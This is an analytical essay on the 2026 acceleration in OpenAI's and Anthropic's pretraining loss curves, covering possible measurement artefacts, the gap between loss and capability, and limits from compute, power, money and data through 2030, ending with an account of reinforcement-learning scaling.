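Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the data for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint and left out the unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times faster. At the earlier rate, the drop over the nine months after the break would have taken more than five years. The factor of seven is uncertain because the fit uses about a dozen points, only some of which come after the break. 机器之心 gives METR's range as roughly 4 to 10.

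Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the curve as support for his view from the year before that pretraining was still improving but had become boring compared with reinforcement learning. That is clearly right for 2026, but in earlier years loss fell much less evenly than the straight line suggests. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone, more than the total fall implied by the fitted rate of 0.022 a year over the whole period before the break. After GPT-4 the curve was nearly flat. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, released almost three years after GPT-4, had about the same pretraining loss. On this reading, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from what it did after pretraining, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception.

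A chart like this can go flat because the company trained new base models that were no better, or because it trained few new ones and kept building on those it had. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have practically the same loss, as one would expect if they shared a base model or had closely related ones. Some of the flatness is therefore probably due to the company choosing to spend effort elsewhere.

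GPT-4.5 was a real attempt to scale up, though, and a rough check suggests that it improved less than the scaling law predicted. The check assumes that the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's code, the floor, is 0.6 and that Karpathy's figure of a tenfold increase in compute is right. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute leaves 66% of the loss above the floor. GPT-4 was 0.31 above the floor, so GPT-4.5 should have been about 0.205 above it, for a loss of about 0.80. Its actual loss was 0.876. A higher floor doesn't explain the gap, because it would have to be about 0.81, and GPT-6.2 Astra is already below that.

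This calculation uses a slope that Hoffmann and colleagues measured on other text, and the slope for code may be shallower. Still, a loss above the predicted curve is what Gwern's definition of a slowdown requires. It is also more consistent with the press reports about Orion than with the view that GPT-4.5 performed as planned but disappointed its users. The model was not a failure, though. It scored 137 on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index, ten points above GPT-4o. That gap is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on Epoch AI's own scale.

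### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which reports the loss of the company's base models since Claude 1. Jared Kaplan was first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer.

Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 in February 2024. Three successive Sonnet models, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released, reached 0.237. Three internal models from August, September and November 2026 had losses of 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225.

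*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the loss curves are comparable. Anthropic's 0.225 therefore does not mean that its models predict text three times better than OpenAI's, at 0.732. Units alone can produce a gap of this size. If a token averages four characters, a loss of 0.80 per token is the same as 0.20 per character. Some text is also easier to predict.

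The shapes of the two trends can still be usefully compared, because dividing a company's recent pace by its earlier pace cancels any constant factor between the units. From Claude 1 to the last of the three Sonnets, Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From April to November 2026 it fell by 0.025, or about 0.043 a year. That is roughly two and a half times the earlier pace, a much smaller speed-up than the factor of seven METR found for OpenAI. It also somewhat overstates Anthropic's speed-up, because the last point is an unreleased model dated by when it existed inside the company, while the earlier points carry release dates, which come later. METR avoided this problem by leaving OpenAI's internal model out of its fit.

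Anthropic's loss stayed flat for eight months, across three Sonnet models, compared with three years for OpenAI. By April 2026, Anthropic's loss was about a tenth lower.

### Whether measurement produced the bend

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of how the company measured it. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible. The measurement could have distorted the curve in several ways, not all in the same direction.

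The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new one has a larger vocabulary and so tends to use fewer, longer tokens. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and a model's average loss is 0.91 per token, for a total of 910. If the new tokenizer covers the same file in 950 tokens, an equally good model has the same total loss but averages 0.96 per token. Without a correction, GPT-4o would look worse than it was, and some of the apparent stagnation after GPT-4 would be due to the tokenizer change. This does not help explain the drop in 2026, because that would require a second tokenizer change, toward shorter tokens, at about the right time.

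Ord's more specific objection is that OpenAI tested its models on code, and developers have been putting more code into their training data. A model can therefore improve at predicting code while improving less at everything else. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested whether the choice of text matters. He measured the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, on web text, code and miscellaneous material, all newer than the models' training data. He converted the scores into a form that does not depend on the tokenizer. Models that did well on one kind of text did well on the others, and his main results hardly changed when he switched between them. This makes Ord's objection less likely to be right, though it doesn't settle the matter for OpenAI, whose training mix is unknown and whose test text comes from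 a single company. Ivanov also found weaker agreement between single datasets than between his mixtures of three datasets.

OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Every model was tested on the same text, so chance differences in difficulty largely cancel, and a drop of 0.15 is unlikely to be luck. The greater risk is that the sample is unrepresentative, for example if much of it is in a programming language or style that recent models were trained on more heavily.

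Training details can also affect the measured loss. Kaplan lists several choices that raise a model's pretraining loss without making the finished product worse, such as decaying the learning rate differently at the end of the run, adding training objectives, and formatting the test text differently from the training text. He lists them because a developer subject to a limit on loss might exploit them, but they also mean that two points on the same curve may differ for reasons unrelated to ability. The software that reads out the model's probabilities can also cause errors. The AI coding company Magic ran open-weight base models on two common inference programs and two kinds of chip, and its *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* reports problems with some of the combinations.

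A commenter on the forum LessWrong accepts the numbers but thinks the bend has a more ordinary cause, which is that OpenAI spent about two years on pretraining runs that went wrong and then fixed them. The commenter cites a December 2025 report in The Information about two OpenAI models, code-named Shallotpeat and Garlic. The commenter suggests that Shallotpeat was the new but flawed pretraining behind GPT-5.2, that Garlic was the repaired version behind GPT-5.3 and 5.4, and that OpenAI applied the lessons to the larger GPT-5.5. Which code name matches which product is guesswork, but the timing fits the curve, where loss starts to improve with GPT-5.3.

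The slope after February 2026 is misleadingly steep if part of the fall in loss was OpenAI catching up with its own earlier model. thezvi notes that GPT-5.5 scored about the same as GPT-4.5, so the first part of the "acceleration" returned OpenAI to a level it had reached a year earlier. One way to remove this effect is to follow only the best released model at each date. The best loss fell by about 0.017 a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and by about 0.066 a year from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which is nearly four times as fast.

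That is closer to Anthropic's two and a half, and Anthropic is a useful comparison because nothing suggests that it had the same run of failures. Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's, but it should not bend at all if recovery from those failures were the only cause. Most likely, pretraining has sped up at both companies and OpenAI's curve exaggerates the change because it starts from an unusually bad period. Even at OpenAI, recovery can't explain all of the improvement, because the entire fall from GPT-4.5's level of 0.876 to 0.761 went beyond the company's previous best, and it happened within 2026.

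### Why capability did not bend at the same time

METR found no acceleration in ECI of the size one might expect if base models suddenly improved several times faster, so a given fall in loss does not produce a fixed gain in ECI.

Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a METR research note of 5 December by Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and a colleague. They suggest that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, which could explain why OpenAI's loss breaks its trend while ECI and a second index, MCI, do not. METR presents this as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its full reports.

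The idea depends on a difference between loss and benchmark scores. Loss measures each prediction separately, and Pachocki says that reasoning in words does not lower it. On benchmarks, a model can usually write at length before it answers, so it can raise its score either by making better individual predictions or by getting more out of a long chain of them. If the models of 2024 and 2025 improved mostly through better use of long chains, ECI would have risen while loss stayed flat. If the 2026 models improved more through better individual predictions and less through better use of chains, ECI could have stayed on its earlier trend while loss fell.

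The dates fit. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that capability growth sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, during OpenAI's flat period. The only one of its four metrics that did not show this was an index built from WeirdML V2, a test that allows only five attempts at submitting working code and no external tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted settings.

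Ivanov used open-weight models to estimate how much each route contributed. He fitted ECI as a linear function of base-model loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation. At a fixed loss, ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0, while the best open-weight models overall gained 13.3 points a year. Roughly half of the progress therefore came without any improvement in text prediction. The half that came with better prediction may not be entirely due to pretraining, because developers who pretrain well may also be better at everything else. Ivanov doubts that the split carries over to the closed laboratories.

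Among Anthropic's internal models, loss and capability are only loosely connected over short stretches. The August model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored slightly worse on Anthropic's capability index (175.8 against 177.4). The two measures agree better over a longer stretch. The November model had both the lowest loss and the highest score, 186.3, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2.

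### Loss against date and loss against compute

A scaling law relates loss to compute. Both companies' charts relate loss to the calendar, and Raschka says he would like to see the same plot with training FLOP along the bottom. To see what is missing, let $a$ stand for algorithmic efficiency, expressed as a multiple of some earlier method's. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents and a good split between parameters and data,

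$$L = E + \frac{c}{(aC)^{0.18}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Loss depends only on the product $aC$. A tenfold increase in compute with unchanged methods gives the same loss as unchanged compute with methods ten times as efficient, and no chart of loss by date can separate them.

Even the product is hard to estimate, because nobody has published a floor for OpenAI's code. Under this formula, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 corresponds to about 13 times as much effective compute if the floor is 0.5, and about 120 times as much if it is 0.65. Either floor is possible, since both are below the 0.68 to 0.70 that Pachocki expects models to reach.

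Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026, including those that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, and many took much less. Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in early 2023, at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. If they are right, several of the best models of 2026 used less than five times as much compute as one of the best models of three years earlier. Under the formula, five times the compute cuts the removable loss by only about a quarter.

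Kaplan concludes that better algorithms have driven most of the growth in capability, and that a model's loss is now a much better guide to its strength than its training compute. Magic claims a more than tenfold gain in pretraining efficiency from better methods. It estimates the gains over Kimi K2 at 2.5 times for Kimi K3 and 3.3 times for Meta's Muse Spark.

Compute still matters. The figure for a single training run leaves out the compute used in the experiments that found the better methods and in producing synthetic training data, so at least part of $a$ comes from compute that the usual count of training FLOP omits. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research. OpenAI has not published the compute behind any of its 13 points, and its balance between larger runs and better methods may be quite different from Anthropic's.

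The next few points on these curves will be harder to interpret than the last few. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would postpone pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Pachocki published his figures as part of a proposal that laboratories agree on limits to loss and stop at each one until they can monitor their models well enough. A flat stretch in 2027 could therefore be a deliberate pause. And if companies promise to limit loss, they will have a reason to report as high a loss as they can. Kaplan points out that this costs them almost nothing, because no customer pays for low pretraining loss.

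## How far compute and data can still grow

Companies may choose to hold pretraining back, but how much further they could scale it depends on supplies of chips, electricity, money and text, and on how much more efficiently new methods use them. Supplies seem sufficient for training runs a few hundred times larger than the largest known one by about 2030. After that, growth will probably slow unless AI brings in much more revenue than it does now.

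### The largest training runs

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the main growth rates. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about five times a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in all. Training costs have grown 3.5 times a year, and since 2023 the computing performance that a dollar buys has grown 1.49 times a year. These figures fit together, because growth in compute is growth in spending multiplied by growth in performance per dollar:

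$$3.5 \times 1.49 \approx 5.2$$

Most of the growth has therefore come from spending more money, which can't go on indefinitely.

The largest known training run, according to Epoch AI, was for xAI's 2025 model Grok 4. It took about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, roughly 25 times the outside estimates for GPT-4. Data on closed models have been limited since early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so nobody outside the labs knows whether the largest runs have kept growing at that rate. Anthropic, at least, seems to use less compute than xAI did for Grok 4. McCandlish has said that most Claude models of 2026 took less than $10^{26}$ FLOP, which is about a fifth of Grok 4's total.

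Hardware is easier to follow, because Epoch AI can estimate it from satellite images and building permits. The usual unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip that does about $10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. Running all of it for three months at 40% of its peak speed would give

$$(1.5 \times 10^{6}) \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times (7.8 \times 10^{6}\ \text{s}) \approx 4.7 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}$$

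That is about nine times Grok 4's total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's largest site, which Amazon built for it in Indiana, had the capacity of 690,000 H100s in March 2026. The same calculation gives a run more than 20 times larger than McCandlish's ceiling. A shortage of hardware is therefore not the only reason Anthropic's runs are small. The company also needs its chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and customers.

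### Chips and electricity

In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. It estimated the largest training run that each possible limit would allow.

| Possible limit | Largest run by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at one campus (1 to 5 gigawatts) | $10^{28}$ to $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Power across several regions (2 to 45 gigawatts) | $2 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{30}$ |
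| Chip manufacturing | $10^{29}$ to $5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Training data | $6 \times 10^{28}$ to $2 \times 10^{32}$ |
| Delays within each training step | $3 \times 10^{30}$ to $10^{32}$ |

The study concluded that training runs of about $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. Training compute would grow by as large a factor from GPT-4 to such a run as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Power would become the limit first, followed by chips.

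More than two years later, the hardware is ahead of that schedule. The study's growth path started from Meta's Llama 3.1, which took $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train, and would put the largest training run at about $1.2 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP by now. Colossus 2 could complete a run of that size in a little over three weeks. It is less clear whether any developer has done so, since Grok 4's training run, the largest that Epoch AI knows of, took less than half as much compute.

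The chips for the full $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP also look attainable. A nine-month run at 8-bit precision, which doubles an H100's speed, would need about 11 million H100-equivalents. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million in total by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, as TPUs, Google's AI chips. OpenAI had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and had been quadrupling its stock each year. If its stock only doubled each year after that, a third of its chips would still be enough for such a run by spring 2030.

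Total production of computing capacity is growing more slowly than it did. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of Nvidia chips. Capacity for running agents also depends on memory and on communication between chips. By an index that counts these, it grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

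Electricity is a tighter constraint, as the 2024 study predicted. It estimated that a run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP would draw about 6 gigawatts, and a later paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, estimates 4 to 16 gigawatts for the largest runs of 2030. Today's largest AI data centres are approaching one gigawatt. The power capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to figures in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and at that pace would reach 6 gigawatts in early 2029. Builders can now finish a gigawatt-scale site in about two years, so there is still time to start one for 2029.

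Computing capacity at the largest site has doubled every seven months, or grown about 3.3 times a year. That is faster than the site's power supply has grown, because newer chips do more work per watt, but slower than the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Longer training runs account for most of the difference. Epoch AI finds that frontier runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, and $3.3 \times 1.4 \approx 4.6$. But runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since better chips and methods arrive in the meantime. Frontier runs will reach that length around 2027. To keep up the fivefold pace after that, developers would have to build larger sites faster or spread one run over several sites.

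Data movement may limit training before any of these do. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* finds that moving data between and within chips limits training beyond about $2 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP, a tenth of what the 2024 study considered feasible. Spreading a run over more chips leaves each chip with less arithmetic to do between exchanges, so it spends more time waiting. Much larger batches could relieve this, but beyond a certain batch size each additional example improves the model less. The limit applies when thousands of chips train a single model in step. It matters much less for thousands of agents working separately, so a company that reached it could still use more chips to run agents, though not for one larger pretraining run.

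### When the money runs out

*Slowdown After 2028* (Nesov, 2025) estimates what AI training systems would cost if they kept growing at their recent pace. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 chips. By 2024, the largest systems had about 100,000 faster chips and cost $4 billion to $5 billion. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was due to have 400,000 to 500,000 even faster chips in 2026, at a cost of $22 billion to $28 billion. From 2022 to 2026, the total computing speed of these systems grew about 160-fold, or by a factor of 3.55 per year. From 2024 to 2026, their cost grew by a factor of 2.35 per year. If cost kept growing at that rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought the 2028 figure was borderline plausible and the 2030 figure was out of reach unless AI had become a transformative commercial success.

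Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar, which Nesov puts at 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase between 2022 and 2028 would then take another 22 years. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, halving the removable part of the loss requires about 50 times the compute. That increase would take two and a half years if compute grows fivefold a year, but almost twelve years at 1.4 times a year.

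One commenter thought this overstated the slowdown, because chips would get cheaper once demand stopped growing and chip designers lost their high profit margins. Nesov replied that margins make up at most 60% of a system's cost, so removing them entirely would save less than three of the 22 years. The commenter used chip production instead of spending to estimate growth of about 1.56 times a year after the slowdown, which is faster but still far below the present pace.

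Later in 2025, Nesov expected the slowdown to come gradually after 2026. If the trend continued, the largest training systems would draw 5 gigawatts in 2028, but Nesov expected them to draw only 2 that year and reach 5 around 2030. The models of 2029 to 2031 would then use 100 to 400 times as much compute as the best models at the time Nesov was writing. If methods did not change, that increase would leave 35% to 44% of today's removable loss. Nesov added that a collapse in AI investment might lower the final figure by up to a factor of three.

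The forecast depended on revenue. Nesov thought a company would need $40 billion to $80 billion a year by 2030 to pay for systems at the lower end of that range. Anthropic's annualized revenue was already more than $47 billion in May 2026. Nesov's 2026 projections are therefore higher, at $8 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP for the largest model of 2029 and $2.2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP for the largest of 2031. Compute would grow nearly fourfold a year until 2029 and about 1.7-fold a year after that. Nesov now expects the largest model to reach Epoch AI's figure for 2030 about a year later than Epoch AI does, so their forecasts for this decade differ little.

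These projections start from the hardware that companies have, so they are better read as estimates of what a company could train than of what it will. Nesov infers $1.3 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP for the largest models of 2026, more than ten times McCandlish's ceiling for most Claude models.

Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion about money by looking at the supply of compute. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute each year while the world's supply triples, their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow no faster than the industry as a whole. For their compute to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has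 begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by 70% a year, while cash from their operations was growing by 23%. If those trends continued, spending would match cash around the third quarter of 2026. The companies would then have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep increasing investment. All five remain profitable, partly because accounting rules spread the cost of a data centre over its lifetime. The Next Web's *Big Tech’s AI spending is catching up with its cash flow* reports that analysts' consensus forecast for AI investment in 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

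Lenders have so far been willing to finance AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that other companies arranged to fund Anthropic's data centres, much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply. For the TPUs, one such company borrows $34.5 billion, buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, and the lease payments repay the lenders. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

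This is good evidence about the next year or two but weaker about 2029. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, has agreed to cover most losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying, and Google supports the leases on the buildings. Investors charged 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without Broadcom's protection. They therefore lent most of the money relying on Broadcom and Google as well as Anthropic, and neither company can guarantee an unlimited amount. Anthropic's spending on compute has been quadrupling each year and was close to $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Two more years at that rate would bring it to about $640 billion a year, nearly as much as analysts expected all the big technology companies together to invest in 2026.

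### How much text is left

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion words of distinct text (about 670 trillion tokens) and would grow by about half by 2030. Much of this text is little use for training. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that summarises Epoch AI's research, puts the stock of high-quality text at about 300 trillion tokens and projects that developers will exhaust it between 2026 and 2032.

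Disclosed training sets are much smaller than that. The developers of Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout reported 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens. To see how much a larger run needs, let $r$ be the number of training tokens per parameter. Then $N = D/r$, and substituting this into $C = 6ND$ gives

$$D = \sqrt{\frac{rC}{6}}$$

The amount of training text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a run with 100 times the compute needs ten times as much text. The Chinchilla ratio is $r = 20$ tokens per parameter. For very sparse mixture-of-experts models, which use about one parameter in 32 for each token, Nesov estimates 240 tokens per active parameter. The estimate is the product of two figures: the ratio of 40 that Meta measured for a large dense model, and a factor of about six from experiments comparing the tokens per active parameter needed by the best sparse models with those needed by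 dense ones.

| Training run | Tokens needed at $r = 20$ | Tokens needed at $r = 240$ |
|---|---|---|
| $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP (as for Grok 4) | 41 trillion | 140 trillion |
| $5 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP (Colossus 2 for about three months) | 130 trillion | 450 trillion |
| $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP (feasible by 2030) | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

A stock of 300 trillion tokens could be plenty for the next large training run or already too small, depending on the model's design. Sparse models reach a given loss with less compute, but partly by using text faster. Training small models far past the compute-optimal point uses text even faster.

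Developers can extend the supply of text by training on it several times. Nesov cites experiments from May 2023 in which up to about five passes over a dataset were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and up to 15 remained somewhat useful. Five passes over 300 trillion tokens would be more than enough for the dense run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP. The sparse run would need more than nine passes, and by then the model would still learn from each pass, but noticeably less.

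The datasets in those experiments had less than a trillion tokens, and one of Nesov's readers doubted that the result would hold for datasets 40 times larger. Ten thousand descriptions of churches may differ in wording and still teach a model roughly one thing, so a very large dataset may already be repetitive. Nesov answered that ordinary scaling laws already include that effect because researchers measure them on such repetitive text. This is right about the first pass through the data, but the 2023 experiments didn't test whether a second pass helps less on a larger dataset.

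In the same experiments, training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia worked better than training once on all of it. But Patel and Han (2026) report in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that stricter filtering eventually gives worse results than a larger dataset of lower average quality, because so little text remains that the model has to see it dozens of times.

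A shortage of text would do less harm than it might seem. In the refitted Chinchilla formula, limited data adds 0.075 to the loss at 1.4 trillion tokens but only about 0.010 at 300 trillion. If the formula still holds so far beyond the data it was fitted to, unlimited extra web text beyond 300 trillion tokens would lower the loss by no more than about 0.010. Any further improvement would have to come from larger models or better text.

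### Synthetic data

Developers also have models write training text on a large scale, but there is little public evidence on how well this synthetic text replaces human text in pretraining. In 2024, Epoch AI speculated that it could increase the supply of training text substantially. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data. They regard it as a crucial open question because their results suggest that better data has driven most of the progress in pretraining, but they have no particular reason to expect synthetic data to fail.

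A model that rewrites a web page can't add facts that neither the page nor its own training contained. Rewriting can still help if models mostly lack rare knowledge, as in the popular explanation of the power law. A model may fail to learn a fact that appears once in a trillion tokens but learn it from twenty paraphrases. Developers can go further in mathematics and programming, because a proof checker or test suite can pick out correct solutions that no human has written, but no comparable tool can check a synthetic history essay. Nesov suspects that poor synthetic text might do more harm than training on the best available text for the sixtieth time.

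Making up for a shortage of data with synthetic text takes extra compute, but the increase is moderate if most of the output is usable. A model with $N$ parameters uses about $2N$ FLOP to write a token and about $6N$ to train on one. If the writer and learner are the same size and every token is kept, training on synthetic text takes about a third more compute than training on existing text. If a filter keeps only one token in ten, the writing takes about $20N$ per useful token, more than three times as much as the training.

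Pretraining loss fell at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. This is weak evidence that data has not yet become a serious limit, because the stock of human text can't have grown much in that time. But neither company has published how much of its training text was synthetic, and a better architecture or larger runs could have produced the same fall.

### Better methods as extra compute

Gains in algorithmic efficiency act like additional compute, because loss depends only on the product of algorithmic efficiency and compute. This product, called "effective compute", is the compute an older method would have needed for the same result. It can keep growing after spending stops rising, so the source of efficiency gains matters for the 2030s.

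Patel and Han tried to separate gains from better data from gains in model design and training. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and a public dataset typical of that year. They trained models with different combinations of recipe and dataset at several sizes, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They compared the models by their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss would not have been a fair measure for models that had learned from different text. These scores are noisier than loss, so Patel and Han repeated runs with different random starting points.

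At $10^{19}$ FLOP, improvements in data between 2019 and 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times the compute, and improvements in models had the same effect as using 3.7 times. These gains were largely independent, since adding one effect for the dataset and one for the model recipe explained 88% of the variation in scores. A developer could therefore benefit from a better dataset without needing a particular architecture. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is well below the threefold yearly saving that Ord uses, although the experiment covered only public methods and data.

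The 2019 dataset was OpenWebText, which has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025 public datasets drew on scrapes of the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to select the text that most improved a model. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of $10^{19}$ FLOP needs only about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText was large enough. The twelvefold gain therefore mostly measures the benefit of better text, not of more text.

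Patel and Han doubt that their ratio applies to frontier models, which take tens of millions of times more compute than the models in their experiment. A small model has little capacity, so the choice of training data matters a lot. A large model may do better when trained on nearly all the data that could be useful, including much that is mediocre. They also think the experiment undervalues work on models, because much of that work made large training runs possible. Methods that keep training stable, or that fit long texts into a chip's memory, do little for a model that already trains without trouble on a few chips.

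These doubts seem justified, so the 12.0 and 3.7 are best treated as results about small models. The finding that data matters a great deal probably carries over to larger models to some extent, since laboratories put so much work into data. It also gives some reason for optimism about future progress, because many improvements in data come from simple trial and error, which AI agents could take over.

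### Methods that need scale

Some methods barely help in small runs but help a lot in large ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as a dense one at $10^{20}$ FLOP and four times as efficient at $10^{25}$.

There is no single answer to how much progress came from better methods, because the result depends on whether the change in method or the increase in scale is counted first, and both calculations are correct. Suppose a developer moves from a dense model at $10^{20}$ FLOP to a mixture-of-experts model at $10^{25}$, raising effective compute 400,000-fold. If the developer changes the design first, the design appears to contribute a factor of 1.1 and scale a factor of about 364,000. If the developer scales up first, scale contributes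 a factor of 100,000 and the design a factor of 4.

Such methods also change the slope of the scaling curve. If the advantage in Davidson's example grows steadily with compute, it rises as about $C^{0.11}$, and effective compute rises as $C^{1.11}$. The removable loss would then halve with about 30 times the compute instead of about 50. Ord's objection that efficiency leaves the shape of the curve unchanged holds for a method that reduces compute by the same factor at every scale, but not for one whose savings grow with compute. However, nobody has published measurements of how many recent improvements are of this kind.

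Davidson asks whether methods could keep improving quickly if compute stopped growing, as it nearly would in Nesov's scenario. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP one year and $3 \times 10^{25}$ the next. If the older methods would have needed $10^{26}$ to match the second model, the new methods seem to be 3.3 times as efficient. But part of that gain may exist only at the larger scale. To exclude that part, the company would have to use the new methods to train a model with the original $10^{25}$ FLOP. If the old methods could match this smaller model with $2.5 \times 10^{25}$, the gain available without more compute would be only 2.5 times.

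Davidson expects the real discrepancy to be small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows only about 50% in three months, so benefits that depend on scale have little effect between measurements. Measuring this often removes most of the bias from the estimate, but a slowdown in compute growth would still slow progress considerably. In the invented example, effective compute grows tenfold in a year when training compute triples, but only 2.5-fold when training compute stays flat. Davidson asks AI companies to publish the real figures.

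## What reinforcement learning adds to a pretrained model

Most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from work done after pretraining, mainly reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with checkable answers. RL raises scores quickly at first, then more slowly as the model nears a ceiling that depends on the base model, training problems and training method. Whether RL has made AI progress permanently faster depends on how far developers can keep raising that ceiling.

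### Attempt, score, update

The training loop that Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is typical. At each step the model receives 48 mathematics problems and writes 16 separate attempts at each, with up to 12,288 tokens of reasoning per attempt. A checker gives each attempt a reward $r$, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt with the others at the same problem:

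$$a_i = r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})$$

If 4 of the 16 attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. The update makes every token in the successful attempts a little more likely and every token in the failed ones a little less likely. The updated model then tries new problems.

If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, every $a_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem one time in ten has an 81% chance of producing a mix of successes and failures, while a model that solves it one time in a thousand has a 1.6% chance. RL therefore depends on a base model that already succeeds occasionally, and better pretraining increases the number of problems RL can use.

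The reward also carries very little information. Ord's essay *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that one token of pretraining text can teach a model at most about 16 bits, the amount needed to pick one token from the vocabulary. The limit is about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is, and it keeps falling as the model improves. A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit, and only after an attempt that may run to thousands of tokens. If the model succeeds one time in a hundred, the reward provides an average of 0.08 bits per attempt.

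Counting bits understates the value of RL, though. Much of the information in ordinary text concerns which of several good wordings the writer chose, whereas the reward concerns whether the answer is right. According to Khatri and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero using only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how RL scales. They tracked the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed, on 1,000 problems that they kept out of training. An S-shaped curve fitted better than a power law:

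$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_{\max} - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

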